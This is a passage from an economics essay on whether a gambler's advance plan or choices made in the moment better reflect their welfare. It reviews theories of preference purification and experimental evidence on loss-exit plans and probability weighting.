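Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject attempts to recover true preferences from distorted choices. They argue that economists who attempt this picture each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. They know of no psychological evidence that such an agent exists. Following Kahneman, they argue that consistent choices need a psychological explanation just as much as inconsistent ones do.

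An inconsistency between two choices does not show which one is wrong. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug asked a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Imagining a person without mental limits may not reveal a fixed preference. Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes the cake or the fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but also has perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows that the display is irrelevant, but he may still find neither cake nor fruit better overall. If he then takes whichever is at the front because he feels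 like it, he breaks no rule of reasoning.

The three-bet gambler already has most of SuperReasoner's advantages, since they know the odds of a fair coin and have only a few results to consider. Perfect self-control would help them carry out a decision, but it would not help them decide whether to follow the plan or their later choice.

Infante and colleagues also deny that probability weighting is an error of reasoning, since people who overweight a long shot still know its odds. They choose as if they believed different odds only by comparison with expected utility theory, which roughly predicts people's choices but does not describe how they make them. Whether people would still want to overweight long shots after reflection is a separate question that evidence can help answer.

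Savage once broke his own axioms of expected utility theory when he faced a pair of choices devised by Allais, which match Raiffa's two urns with prizes half as large. Like most people, he chose a certain $500,000 in the first, and in the second he chose a 10% chance of $2,500,000 over an 11% chance of $500,000. He then rewrote the gambles as prizes on 100 lottery tickets and saw that, in each choice, 89 tickets paid the same whichever option he picked. Considering only the other 11, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He changed his second choice to match and felt that he had corrected an error.

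Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they deny that it had to end as it did. Savage had added a third choice to two that already conflicted, and he trusted the new one most. Someone else might trust one of the original choices more. For the three-bet gambler, Savage's method would favour the choice in the moment, because it sets aside the branch where the first coin wins, and on the branch where it loses the gambler prefers to bet again. Machina's method takes the winning branch into account and favours the plan. Reflection can make the gambler consistent by either method, so it does not reveal a preference that was there all along.

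Infante and colleagues would still let the physician use Bleichrodt and colleagues' procedure to turn conflicting answers into a workable rule, as long as nobody claims to have found the patient's real preferences. Bleichrodt and colleagues sometimes defend the procedure similarly, admitting that the existence of true preferences is controversial and that they are making the best of poor data.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that an analyst can look for better-informed preferences without assuming an inner agent. An informed preference is one a person can form from accurate information and careful judgement. The tests are whether it rests on accurate information and is reasonably consistent with the person's other preferences, and they do not depend on any particular mental process. Fumagalli adds that satisfying such preferences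 tends to serve people better. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a may accept a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss, and experiments show that people are often willing to revise such choices when they notice the inconsistency.

This answers the charge that every attempt to improve on people's choices needs an imaginary person inside them. It does not settle the case of the three-bet gambler, who passes both tests before going in and again after a loss. The gambler knows the odds both times, and cumulative prospect theory never produces circular rankings of gambles. The information test rules out only the naive gambler's decision to go in, which rests on a false forecast. Fumagalli accepts that an analyst can sometimes find only upper and lower limits on what an option is worth to someone, such as the $4 and $5.40 between which the gambler's choices about leaving conflict.

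### Valuing the options instead

If there is no hidden preference to find, an analyst needs another standard. Sugden proposes the opportunity criterion, which ranks sets of options rather than the options themselves. Under this criterion, Thoma (2020) explains in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, a person is better off whenever they gain an option and lose none. Sugden means it to persuade citizens, not to guide a planner who decides what is good for them. Infante and colleagues suggest that people who know their choices vary with context might still want public officials to respect those choices.

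The opportunity criterion ranks an ordinary casino above one that sends everybody home after a first loss, because the ordinary casino offers everything the strict one does and also the chance to keep playing after a loss. The naive gambler leaves after a first win in either casino. Valued at the time of entry, however, this gambler's evening is worth −0.636 in the ordinary casino and −0.177 in the strict one.

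Sugden (2007), in *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable*, argues that it is good to have the opportunity to take a series of individually reasonable steps, even if a change of preferences along the way makes the series end in a clear loss. A gambler who keeps replacing one plan with another until they lose everything in one-cent bets is close to this case. Each new plan looks better to them than stopping, so on Sugden's principle the opportunity to keep playing is valuable.

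This argument relies on an unusual idea of what a person is. Schubert doubts that most people could endorse the criterion. In a reply, *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden describes people who regard the preferences they will act on in future as their own, even if they do not yet know them or wish they would be different. His *Paternalism and entrepreneurship* uses a model that divides each person into a Planner and a Doer, and identifies the continuing person with the Doers at all points in time. On this view, the gambler who has just lost is as much the real gambler as the one who walked in.

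A gambler may want both the freedom to continue and a limit. The criterion supports a revisable limit, because the gambler gains a way to record an intention and loses nothing. A binding limit is harder to judge. The sophisticated gambler, who would otherwise stay at home, could sign a contract that holds them to the whole plan and so get an evening worth 0.129. Judged by the options open at the door, a casino that offers this contract is better than one that doesn't. But someone who signs it can't play on after a first loss or go home with $10 after a first win, even though they would want to at those points. Judged by the options open to the Doer at each moment, the contract takes away opportunities that the gambler would have used. The criterion therefore supports the binding limit at the door and counts against it during play, unless the analyst first decides which moment matters.

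The criterion also doesn't help the physician. An unconscious patient can't choose an option, so the physician has to rank the treatments in some other way.

### A defence of ranking the options

Thoma thinks that Sugden gives up on ranking options too soon, but agrees that people have no complete set of hidden preferences. If such preferences were real states of mind, everyone who made Allais's pair of choices would be acting against their own better judgement, yet most of them do not seem weak-willed. If these preferences are only what someone would prefer under ideal conditions, they may be a poor guide to that person's interests now. A person who had all the available information might not want to read or learn, but that does not make reading pointless for someone who lacks it.

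Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives this criticism because it does not depend on hidden preferences. People have desires about features of their options and combine them into an overall preference only when they have to choose. If someone always chooses one option over another, their desires are probably clear enough to rank the two. If the choice varies with the frame and no factual mistake explains it, their desires may be too imprecise to rank the options, and the analyst should leave them unranked.

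A gambler may want a chance to win $30, hate losing $10, and want to get back to even after a loss. The first two may matter more to them before they start playing, and the third after a loss. If so, they make no mistake at either point, and nothing about their desires makes leaving better than playing on.

A critic could answer that a rational person should settle on one way of combining their desires and stick to it, because others can exploit someone who keeps changing. Thoma allows that rationality may require this. But if the gambler could equally well have settled on another way, an analyst who imposes one of them treats the gambler's desires as more precise than they are.

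However, the three-bet gambler is not an obvious example of imprecise desires. Their α, λ and δ are exact, they reverse the plan after every first loss, and at the door they would accept a charge of up to $5.40 for leaving. Their view at the door and their view after a loss are each definite, so Thoma's account fits them only if the imprecision lies in how much one should count against the other.

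Fumagalli doubts that Thoma's move from preferences to desires gains much. The attitudes Bernheim relies on could themselves count as preferences. An analyst who starts from desires also has to say which of them are basic, and why reasoning should leave those unchanged. The wish to get back to even raises this problem. It could be a basic desire or only a side effect of measuring gains and losses from the money the gambler brought in, and the bet after a first loss would look the same in either case. If the wish is basic, playing on may serve the gambler as well as leaving does. If it is a side effect, the gambler might lose it on reflection, and the case for leaving would be stronger.

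## How far play departs from plans, and whether rewording the question closes the gap

If the wish to get back to even is only a side effect of how gamblers count wins and losses, rewording the choice might remove it. Heimer and colleagues tested this after measuring how far people depart from their plans, both at a brokerage and in an experiment. They published the study in the *American Economic Review* in January 2025. The detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper, and the published abstract reports the same findings.

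### Traders who had to set limits

The brokerage data cover 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries between June 2013 and August 2015. They traded contracts for difference, which pay out the change in an asset's price without the trader owning the asset. Most of the trades were on currencies, and most used borrowed money. For each position, traders had to set a loss and a gain at which the brokerage would close it automatically. They could later move either limit or close the position themselves.

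Most often, traders planned to exit sooner on a loss than on a gain. This loss-exit strategy, with the loss limit closer than the gain limit, was the usual one for 46 per cent of traders, while 32 per cent usually chose the opposite, a gain-exit strategy. The other 22 per cent usually set the two limits equally far away, which was the brokerage's default. Traders opened 39 per cent of individual positions with a loss-exit strategy and 34 per cent with a gain-exit one.

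Once a position was open, traders moved towards gain-exit. When they were losing, their most common change was to move the loss limit further away. When they were winning, they most often closed the position by hand before it reached the gain limit. In the median position, the gain limit was initially further away than the loss limit by 3.9 per cent of the trader's own stake. By the end, the loss limit was further away by 5.5 per cent.

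Heimer and colleagues also compared the skew of the returns. Skew is positive when a few large gains balance many small losses, and negative when a few large losses balance many small gains. They simulated what traders would have earned by leaving their first limits alone and found a skew of +0.3. The traders' actual returns had a skew of −3.29. Traders closed fewer than 40 per cent of positions at a loss, but those losses were much larger than the gains. The two skew figures are not quite comparable, because the simulation excluded positions with equal limits and drew each price movement independently of the last.

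These limits are an uncertain guide to a trader's plan. The brokerage required everyone to set them, and traders knew they could change them at no cost, so some may have typed in any values that would let them open the position.

### Planners and free players

The main experiment removes that doubt. Heimer and colleagues recruited 295 people online and offered them fair bets of 50 cents. One group of 97 could take a single bet. Another 99 people, the free players, received $13 and could make up to 26 bets, deciding after each whether to continue. The last 99, the planners, could also make up to 26 bets, but first had to set binding limits on the gain and the loss at which they would stop. They then decided whether to start betting.

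Of the planners who entered the gamble, 84 per cent had chosen a loss-exit plan and 7 per cent a gain-exit plan. On average, they planned to stop after gaining $7.99 or losing $4.20, so the average gain limit was 1.9 times the average loss limit. Heimer and colleagues describe the gain limit as more than three times the loss limit because they averaged each person's ratio.

The free players did the reverse. They were 19 percentage points more likely to take the second bet after losing the first than after winning it. In the third and fourth rounds, those who had lost the first bet were about 27 points more likely to still be playing. From the seventh round on, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance. Heimer and colleagues sorted people by the result of the first bet because chance alone decides it, whereas people who are behind in the tenth round are there partly because they chose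 to keep playing.

Most planners, unlike the three-bet gambler, did not intend to leave after a single loss. At most 16 per cent can have planned to leave after a single win, because that is the smallest possible gain limit and so rules out a loss-exit plan. The share who planned to leave after a single loss was only 3 points higher, or about 19 per cent at most. More than four in five planners therefore meant to bet again after a first loss, as the free players tended to do. After the first bet, the two groups differed at least partly because free players left when they won. They differed over losses later, when planners would have reached their limits and free players could carry on.

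### Why the planners and the free players were different people

It is hard to compare a person's plan with their own later play. If the plan is binding, there is no later choice to observe. If it is not binding, people lose nothing by setting it carelessly, and stating it may change how they play. Heimer and colleagues therefore randomly assigned people either to plan or to play freely, so that the only systematic difference between the groups was when they decided.

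The experiment shows that plans and play differ on average, but not how many people reverse their own plans, because nobody in it both made a binding plan and played freely. Strack and Taubinsky describe a consistent person whose taste for betting varies, and such variation could also produce some of the difference.

More people gambled when they could commit to a plan, so the planners who gambled may have differed from the free players who gambled. To allow for this, Heimer and colleagues assumed that everyone put off by free play would have chosen a loss-exit plan, and removed that many loss-exit planners from the comparison. The skew of the planners' expected results fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, and the difference between the two groups' results remained statistically significant.

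### Experiments that disagree about what people plan

Heimer and colleagues asked for plans as a pair of limits, and people might plan differently if asked another way. In *Hold on to it?*, Ploner (2017) asked students at the University of Trento to invest 100 tokens. The roll of a die would either lose them 40 tokens or add between 20 and 60, and they could then sell or hold on for a second roll. Some students decided after seeing the first result. Others had to decide before the first roll what they would do after a win and after a loss, and could not change their minds. In a later part of the experiment, students received the amount a winner or loser would have had, without having won or lost anything, and chose whether to bet once.

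| How the students chose | Bet after a win (or with a winner's money) | Bet after a loss (or with a loser's money) |
|---|---|---|
| Binding plan | 61% | 37% |
| Decision after the first result | 54% | 74% |
| Same money, no earlier win or loss (students who had decided after the result) | 58% | 61% |

Ploner's students planned to hold on more often after a win than after a loss, but in practice they held on more often after a loss, as in the main experiment by Heimer and colleagues. In the fair version of the bet, where the possible gain was also 40 tokens, 28 per cent planned to hold on after a loss, and 71 per cent did so when they could decide afterwards. Winners' choices did not differ significantly between the two groups, so most of the reversal came from losers.

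The last row of the table shows that having less money does not explain the keener betting after a loss. Students who were simply given 60 tokens, the amount a loser had left, bet about as often as those given a winner's larger sum. Only students who had lost 40 tokens themselves were keener to bet. This fits a gambler who still measures gains and losses from the original 100 tokens, and it suggests that betting after a loss depends heavily on how the person came to have less money.

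Barkan and Busemeyer (2003), in *Modeling Dynamic Inconsistency with a Changing Reference Point*, reached a different result about plans. Their participants had to take a first gamble, said beforehand whether they would take a second, and then chose again after the first result. Their final choices often contradicted their plans. According to Heimer and colleagues, these participants planned to bet more after a loss than after a gain. Someone who plans this way and then bets even more after a loss has exceeded their plan without reversing it.

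The shortness of the series does not explain the disagreement by itself. If the three-bet gambler had to take the first of two bets, their best plan would still be to leave after a loss, worth −0.013. Leaving after a win and playing on after a loss would be worth −0.423. Without probability weighting, however, the second plan is better, at −0.224 against −0.267. People who give long shots little extra weight would therefore plan what Barkan and Busemeyer's participants planned. A compulsory first gamble also includes people who would never have chosen to play, and their tastes may differ from those of people who enter for the chance of a winning run.

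Ebert and Voigt (2023), in *Eliciting Stopping Times*, let people make almost any plan for up to five fair bets of 25 pence. Each possible running total appeared as a ball in a triangle, and participants marked every ball as a place to stop or continue. Most plans were loss-exit, so people prefer such plans even when they aren't asked to set two limits. But the plans were rarely as simple as a fixed limit, and rules with a loss limit that rises as winnings grow were about 3.5 times as common. Under such a rule, a player who is two bets up might leave after losing one.

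Ebert and Voigt point out that someone who departs from a plan picked from a restricted menu may be following a plan that was not on it. Heimer and colleagues let planners choose only fixed limits, so a free player who leaves while still ahead could be keeping to a loss limit that rises with their winnings. However, a rising limit does not explain why free players left after winning the first bet, when they had lost nothing yet. Nor does it explain why traders moved their loss limits further away, since a rising limit moves closer.

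Ebert and Voigt's participants then played ten more times, one bet at a time, with their own plan on the screen as the default choice. They followed it in about 86 per cent of decisions. When they departed from it, they tended to stop a little earlier if they were ahead and go on a little longer if they were behind. In a separate experiment by Heimer and colleagues, about four in five people who reached a limit they could override did so. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Ebert and Voigt include every decision, many of which will have been ones where people wanted to do what they had planned, while Heimer and colleagues include only people who had reached the point where they had planned to stop.

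Making the plan the default may also have helped. Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017) compared investors whose planned sales went through automatically with investors who only received a reminder. According to Ploner's summary, automatic sales made people much more willing to sell at a loss, but reminders did not. This suggests that remembering a plan is not enough to make people keep to it.

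Ebert and Voigt mention an experiment by Antler and Arad in which people choosing among five ready-made strategies often picked a gain-exit one. *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Frey and Köster, 2023) derives loss-exit plans, and people's later revisions of them, from a different theory, in which outcomes that stand out get more attention. Loss-exit plans therefore do not prove that cumulative prospect theory is correct, and an analyst who uses its parameters to calculate how much a departure from the plan harms the gambler is relying on more than the reversal itself.

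Recent evidence supports the pattern in play more than the pattern in plans. Across three experiments in *Gambling for redemption*, a preprint, people were more likely to gamble after an unfortunate event than after a fortunate one. *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping* (2023), in its November 2025 version, reports that skilled players are more likely than less skilled ones to leave after a gain and stay after a loss, and suggests that they may be playing until they reach an income target. If so, this pattern is their plan, and an observer who saw only their play would be wrong to call it a lapse. Neither paper repeats the comparison between planners and free players. Of the 17 works that the economics index IDEAS lists as citing the working paper by Heimer and colleagues, none is presented as a replication in its title.

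### Changing the question but not the options

Heimer and colleagues accept that measuring the gap between plan and play does not show which one to defer to, because the same psychological distortions affect both. To decide, they use a method that Bernheim and Taubinsky set out in 2018, which builds on the framework of options and frames. The analyst changes how a choice is presented without changing what the person can get, and looks for evidence about which choices are mistakes.

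Economists have used the method to study sales taxes. Shoppers may buy more when the displayed price leaves out the tax, although they pay the same at the till. The analyst has good reason to trust the choices made with the full price, because a shopper who overlooks the tax is wrong about what the product costs. The change of wording shows how much this mistake affects what people buy, but we know independently that it is a mistake.

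Heimer and colleagues applied the method to 160 people, who began in the same way as the free players. After seeing the result of the first bet, these people stated the most they were willing to lose and to gain in total, counting earlier wins and losses, instead of simply choosing whether to stop or continue. Someone who had lost 50 cents could leave by giving 50 cents as their loss limit, or bet at least once more by giving $1. This was meant to make people think more about where they would end up and less about the bet that had just gone badly. Heimer and colleagues cite the view, from research in psychology and neuroscience, that compulsive gamblers pay too much attention to earlier results.

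The answers were loss-exit again. On average, people named a gain nearly three times as large as the loss. The ratio was 2.36 for those who had lost the first bet and 3.34 for those who had won it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their choices produced results with a skew of +0.61, whereas the results of the free players in the main experiment were negatively skewed. Heimer and colleagues conclude that the plan is the right standard for judging the gambler's welfare and that departures from it are costly mistakes, and they estimate the cost by simulation.

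### Whether the answers support the original plan

These answers weaken the argument for trusting the later choice because the gambler then knows how losing feels. About half the people who gave them had just lost and knew how it felt, but they still named a smaller loss than gain. If that experience were the whole reason free players keep playing after losing, it should have affected these answers too.

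But a gambler who gives a loss-exit answer after a loss is not necessarily returning to the original plan. The gambler with unlimited one-cent bets, for example, plans to stop at 1 cent down or 19 up, but replaces that plan as soon as they lose a cent. They would also replace it after winning a cent, because they would then prefer to stop on falling back to zero or reaching 20 up. At that point the new plan is worth about 2.6 to them, compared with 1.8 for the original plan and 1 for leaving. If asked for total limits after the first bet, this gambler would name a small loss and a large gain whether they had won or lost, and their results would have a positive skew, even though they had abandoned the original plan in both cases.

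A fixed plan and a series of new ones therefore predict the same kind of answer. But someone who returns to the original plan names the same limit on total losses after a win as after a loss, while someone who makes a new plan allows a larger total loss after losing. The ratios of 2.36 and 3.34 slightly favour new plans, but the difference could easily be noise. Heimer and colleagues do not report a comparison of the loss limits people named before the first bet with those they named after it.

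We also can't tell from an average ratio what people did about the next bet. Someone who is 50 cents down and names a $2 loss and a $5 gain has given a loss-exit answer but will bet again, just like a free player. In the three-bet gambler's case, the dispute is about that next bet. To learn whether the new wording changed the decision, we would need the share of losers who chose to leave at once under each wording.

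It also matters whether the answers were binding for later rounds, which Heimer and colleagues do not say in the main text. They argue that the new wording leaves people's opportunities unchanged, because each answer amounts to leaving or continuing as a free player would. That is true of the next bet, but if the limits also held afterwards, people were choosing something that free players could not have. The three-bet gambler, for example, would rather have a recovery plan they are sure to carry out than one they will break. A binding answer would change the options as well as the frame, and the method allows only a change of frame. If the limits did not hold, people were really choosing only whether to take the next bet. The rest of their answer was an intention, and most people in the experiment with revisable limits overrode theirs.

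The wording of the question may have pushed people towards loss-exit plans. A cautious person asked for the most they are willing to lose will name a small sum. Asking for the most they are willing to gain is odd, since nobody minds gaining more, and a person with no plan might name a large sum. Heimer and colleagues found that most people offered a one-off bet with the same skew as the plans chose it over one with the skew of free play, which is evidence that people do like this kind of risk before they start. Ebert and Voigt's participants, who named no limits, also preferred loss-exit plans. But neither group had just lost a bet, so these results can't show how much the question shaped the answers of people who had.

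The word "total" also matters because it prompts people to count from the money they started with, as they would have done when they arrived, and to treat everything since as one unit. An experimenter could instead ask the same people how much more they were willing to lose from here. The options would be identical, but people might name a different limit, and the analyst would then have two answers and no reason yet to trust either.

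In the sales tax case, the better frame gives shoppers a fact they would otherwise miss. The gamblers weren't missing a fact like that, because Heimer and colleagues told them the odds, let them draw ten sample results beforehand, and showed the free players their running total after each bet. The reworded question may still have corrected something, such as a habit of judging each bet alone and forgetting the larger win that several more bets could bring. A free player who leaves after a first win for that reason has arguably overlooked an option. This is the strongest argument for treating the new answers as an improvement, but it is weaker than an argument based on not knowing a price, and it supports a choice that considers all the remaining bets, as the recovery plan also does.

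Without a reason of this kind, the extra frame cannot help rank the plan above free play, because adding a choice to the welfare-relevant domain never adds a ranking under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. Heimer and colleagues can get that ranking only by removing the free players' choices, and having two frames against one does not justify removing them.

A defender of the choice in the moment could accept a stricter version of the test. The experimenter would ask people for a binding limit on their total losses before the first bet, and ask the same people again after they had lost that amount. The experimenter would also ask some of them how much more they would lose from here, and record whether they took the next bet. If losers gave their first limit again under both wordings, it would be hard to argue that they wanted to play past it. If they allowed a larger total loss after each losing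 bet, Heimer and colleagues would have measured a new plan each time, and it would match the old one only in shape.

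## Whether the taste for long shots is a mistake

Gamblers who restated their original limit after losing might only be repeating a mistake. People like loss-exit plans largely because they overweight a small chance of a big win. The plan can express a true preference if that extra weight is a taste, but if it is an error, the plan is no better evidence of what they truly prefer than the play that departs from it.

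Most of the rival positions depend on whether the taste for long shots is a mistake. Machina advises gamblers to keep applying the preferences behind the plan, which helps them only if those preferences are sound. Bernheim and Rangel set aside choices that rest on a failure to process information, so an error in handling small chances could rule out both the plan and the later bets. Economists who use expected utility theory to correct gamblers' choices assume that giving small chances extra weight is an error, while Infante and colleagues reject that assumption.

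### How much weighting the plan needs

A liking for long shots does not fully explain the three-bet gambler's plan. They go in only because they both overweight the small chance of winning all three bets and underweight the even chance of losing $10. If they overweighted the winning run but counted the loss at its true probability, the plan would be worth −0.091. If they underweighted the loss but counted the winning run at its true probability, it would be worth −0.050.

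Wanting a shot at $30 is easier to understand than wanting to treat an even chance of losing $10 as if it were about one in three. A defender could answer that both come from caring more about remarkable results than ordinary ones, but that is a broader taste than one for long shots.

The weighting could also be part taste and part error. If taste alone would put δ above about 0.66, roughly a third of the way from the gambler's actual 0.5 to 1, the gambler should stay at home. But after a first loss, the gambler would prefer to bet even if they took every probability at face value. An error in weighting would therefore cast more doubt on the plan than on the choice in the moment, unless measuring losses from the money they brought in is also an error.

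### Buying the same risk in one go

Heimer and colleagues tested whether people like the risk itself, apart from anything they enjoy about a series of bets. They built two one-off lotteries, one with the skew that planners' limits would produce and the other with the skew of free players' actual results. They let 148 new participants choose either lottery or keep their money. Of these, 76.4 per cent took a risk, and 77.0 per cent of the risk-takers chose the lottery matched to planned play, so about 59 per cent of all participants chose that lottery and 18 per cent chose the other. When another 49 people had to choose between the two lotteries, 80 per cent took the one matched to planned play.

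These people had no streak to follow and no later decisions to make, so they must have liked the spread of possible results. But that may not explain all of the appeal of a series of gambles. Heimer and colleagues describe the 76.4 per cent as close to the share of planners who chose to start gambling, yet in their main experiment that share was 95 per cent (94 of 99). Some planners may also have liked setting their own limits, or enjoyed playing.

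People might also believe that quitting while behind raises their average winnings. To check this, Heimer and colleagues told one group that every strategy has an expected value of zero. In that group 95.68 per cent entered, compared with 95.39 per cent of those not told this. If many people had entered because of this false belief, the explanation should have clearly reduced entry.

However, the explanation corrects only one mistake. Someone can know that the average is zero and still misjudge how much an unlikely prize is worth to them. The choice between the one-off lotteries has the same limitation. People made it before seeing any result, as planners do, so whatever distorts a plan could also distort that choice.

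Heimer and colleagues also cite research in which people were less sensitive to rare events when they learned the odds by trying gambles than when they were told the odds. This could mean that experience corrects an exaggerated interest in long shots, or that people who try a gamble only a few times rarely see the rare prize.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

If overweighting is an error, people should want to correct it once they see it. People can see a conflict between two of their choices more easily than they can see a decision weight. Probability weighting causes such conflicts by leading people to break the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

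Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mainly Ohio State undergraduates, whether they wanted various rules to choose lotteries for them. One rule was the independence axiom, which 83 per cent accepted. The participants then chose between lotteries themselves, and three-quarters of those who had accepted independence broke it at least once. Finally, they saw the rule beside their choices and could change the choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict as it was. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

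Nielsen and Rehbeck found that, across six axioms, people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13 per cent. People were less willing to change their choices to fit independence. To see whether people would adapt to any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of independence, a preference between two gambles reverses whenever both are mixed with a third. They then repeated the independence part online with 500 people.

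| Rule the person had accepted and broken | Conflicts | Changed the lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the remaining cases, people made changes that still left a conflict. Online, those who had accepted the absurd rule changed their choices to fit it as often as others did to fit independence. Many revisions may therefore come from a wish to be consistent with earlier answers, or from inattention, which Nielsen and Rehbeck think was more common online. Online participants who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to drop independence. Those who did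 better were about equally likely to do either, which would be surprising if changing the choices meant recognizing a mistake.

Leaving a conflict alone may not be a considered decision either. In a version where refusing a rule cost $1, people left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first chance to revise and 65 per cent at their last, probably because they were tired.

Even if people sincerely revise inconsistent choices, that doesn't necessarily show that a taste for long shots is a mistake. Someone who takes a certain $8 over an 80 per cent chance of $12, but prefers a 4 per cent chance of $12 to a 5 per cent chance of $8, can become consistent by changing either choice, and only switching to the 5 per cent chance of $8 gives up the longer shot. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design their experiment to show whether people became more cautious. A consistent person can also like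 long shots, since an expected utility model can fit the three-bet gambler's plan.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, looked at which way people change their choices when they reconsider them. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, in several forms that expected utility theory treats as equivalent. When two answers conflicted, the students said whether it made sense for the answers to differ and could then change either or both. Among the 237 who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistent choices fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of possible cases.

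These students changed 46.0 per cent of inconsistent answers when asked to reconsider, but only 1.9 per cent of answers that already agreed, so being asked to reconsider was not enough to make people change their minds. This comparison cannot rule out pressure to be consistent, because there was no such pressure where answers already agreed. A better test is whether the revised answers matched across the two sessions, since students who only wanted to be consistent could have settled on different answers each time. Agreement between sessions was 68.1 per cent for first answers and 72.2 per cent for final ones, so the students' answers seem to have become slightly more stable.

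When students explained why they had changed an answer, they said in 45.7 per cent of responses that they had made a mistake at first, and in 38.4 per cent that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the axioms. But the second response fits the view of Infante and colleagues at least as well, since it describes someone forming a preference rather than uncovering one.

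Students who changed their answers tended to switch to the riskier option, but the students' estimated average risk aversion stayed the same. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the switches to careless first answers. In their explanation, most students were willing to take the risks on offer, but some had chosen the safer option through random slips. As the slips became rarer, more students chose the riskier option.

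The experiment did not test long shots, because its chances were all 50 or 25 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gains gives a 25 per cent chance a weight of 0.29, so the students had little overweighting to correct.

One result bears on Machina's idea that past risks still count. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had earlier given up a safer option to reach the same decision. Expected utility theory rules this out, but these inconsistencies were about as common after reflection (14.2 per cent of possible cases) as before (13.9 per cent). A minority may therefore still think that how they reached a decision matters, though about as many became more cautious as became bolder.

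Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that Nielsen and Rehbeck made the axioms look too attractive by presenting them beside absurd rules, and left out people who had rejected an axiom from the start. They ran a similar experiment with 237 people in Bonn, without the absurd rules, and let everyone reconsider all their choices. They classified a violation as a mistake if the person changed the lottery choices and ended up accepting the axiom, and as intentional if the person rejected the axiom and kept violating it. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either description were intentional.

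This result may exaggerate how deliberate people were. Participants had to click a button before they could change anything, so someone who had rejected an axiom and then did nothing counted as violating it on purpose. Herweg and colleagues also chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the axioms, such as avoiding regret when the option they turned down would have paid more. A wish to avoid regret is different from a taste for long shots, and the researchers did not test the independence axiom.

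### The same pattern without any risk

Revision experiments depend on what people say or do after someone points out a conflict. Another approach is to give people a task with a right answer and see whether they make the same apparent mistake. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value guaranteed payments that were split up to look like lotteries. For example, 10 of 100 boxes might hold $25 and the rest nothing. A lottery pays whatever is in one box drawn at random, while a guaranteed payment based on the same boxes pays a hundredth of the total, or $2.50.

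In Oprea's experiment, people valued certain payments made up of several parts as if they were overweighting small probabilities, often as strongly as with lotteries. A taste for long shots can't explain this, because the payments involved no chance. People also behaved as if they were loss averse when they could not lose. Those who made these errors with certain payments tended to show the same pattern with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of valuing something with several parts.

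Data Colada, a blog on research methods, criticised the study, pointing out that dozens and possibly hundreds of others have found the prospect theory pattern, such as paying more than $1 for a 1 per cent chance of $100. Those findings show that the pattern is real, but it could still be a consistent error rather than a taste. The more serious criticism is that many participants were confused about the task, so Banki and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a smaller group of them. Oprea replies that their analysis overstates the confusion and that the smaller group still shows the pattern on average, although this is not visible in the median answer.

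Confused participants may still resemble ordinary gamblers in some ways, since gamblers can be confused too. The dispute matters most for people who understood the task, because if they valued the certain payments correctly and still overvalued long shots, this would look much more like a taste. Even Oprea's result is compatible with some taste, since a person may misjudge a payment in many parts and also enjoy the chance of a big win.

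Other researchers trace these patterns to imprecise perception. *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias* (2017) proposes that people base their choices on inexact mental impressions of the amounts at stake, which would explain why they answer the same question differently at different times and turn down small bets that are in their favour. People could perceive probabilities inexactly too. Suppose a person is unsure how to picture a stated chance and shifts their estimate a tenth of the way towards a typical chance of 30 per cent. They then treat 1 per cent as 3.9 per cent and 90 per cent as 84 per cent. Their choices would look like probability weighting even though they have no liking for long shots.

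If so, an analyst could try to find what the gambler would choose without such limits. Woodford (2017) proposes this standard in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science* and suggests two ways to apply it. One is to look for a setting in which people choose without distortion. The other is to model how a person with limited attention would pursue their goals, and infer the goals from their choices. With the second method, the analyst can infer a preference that nobody has ever acted on directly.

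Woodford also discusses a theory by Gabaix and Laibson in which people undervalue future rewards because they imagine them imprecisely. They see consequences more clearly as they get closer, so an earlier choice isn't more trustworthy than a later one. A gambler may similarly find it easier to grasp the even chance in the next bet than the 1 in 8 chance of three wins in a row. If so, that is a reason to trust the choice in the moment more than the plan, although doing so would not correct for how the gambler counts losses.

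If loss aversion is also a mistake, as Oprea's results suggest it is for many people, there is less reason to worry about either choice. With both loss aversion and the taste for long shots corrected, the plan and the actual play differ in value by only about 40 cents for the three-bet gambler.

### A test that could separate taste from error

There is good evidence that people like loss-exit risks before they start, but only weak evidence that they would still like them after correcting their mistakes. For the three-bet gambler, the plan is not worth taking if even a modest share of δ is error. It would therefore be unsafe to treat all of δ as a taste.

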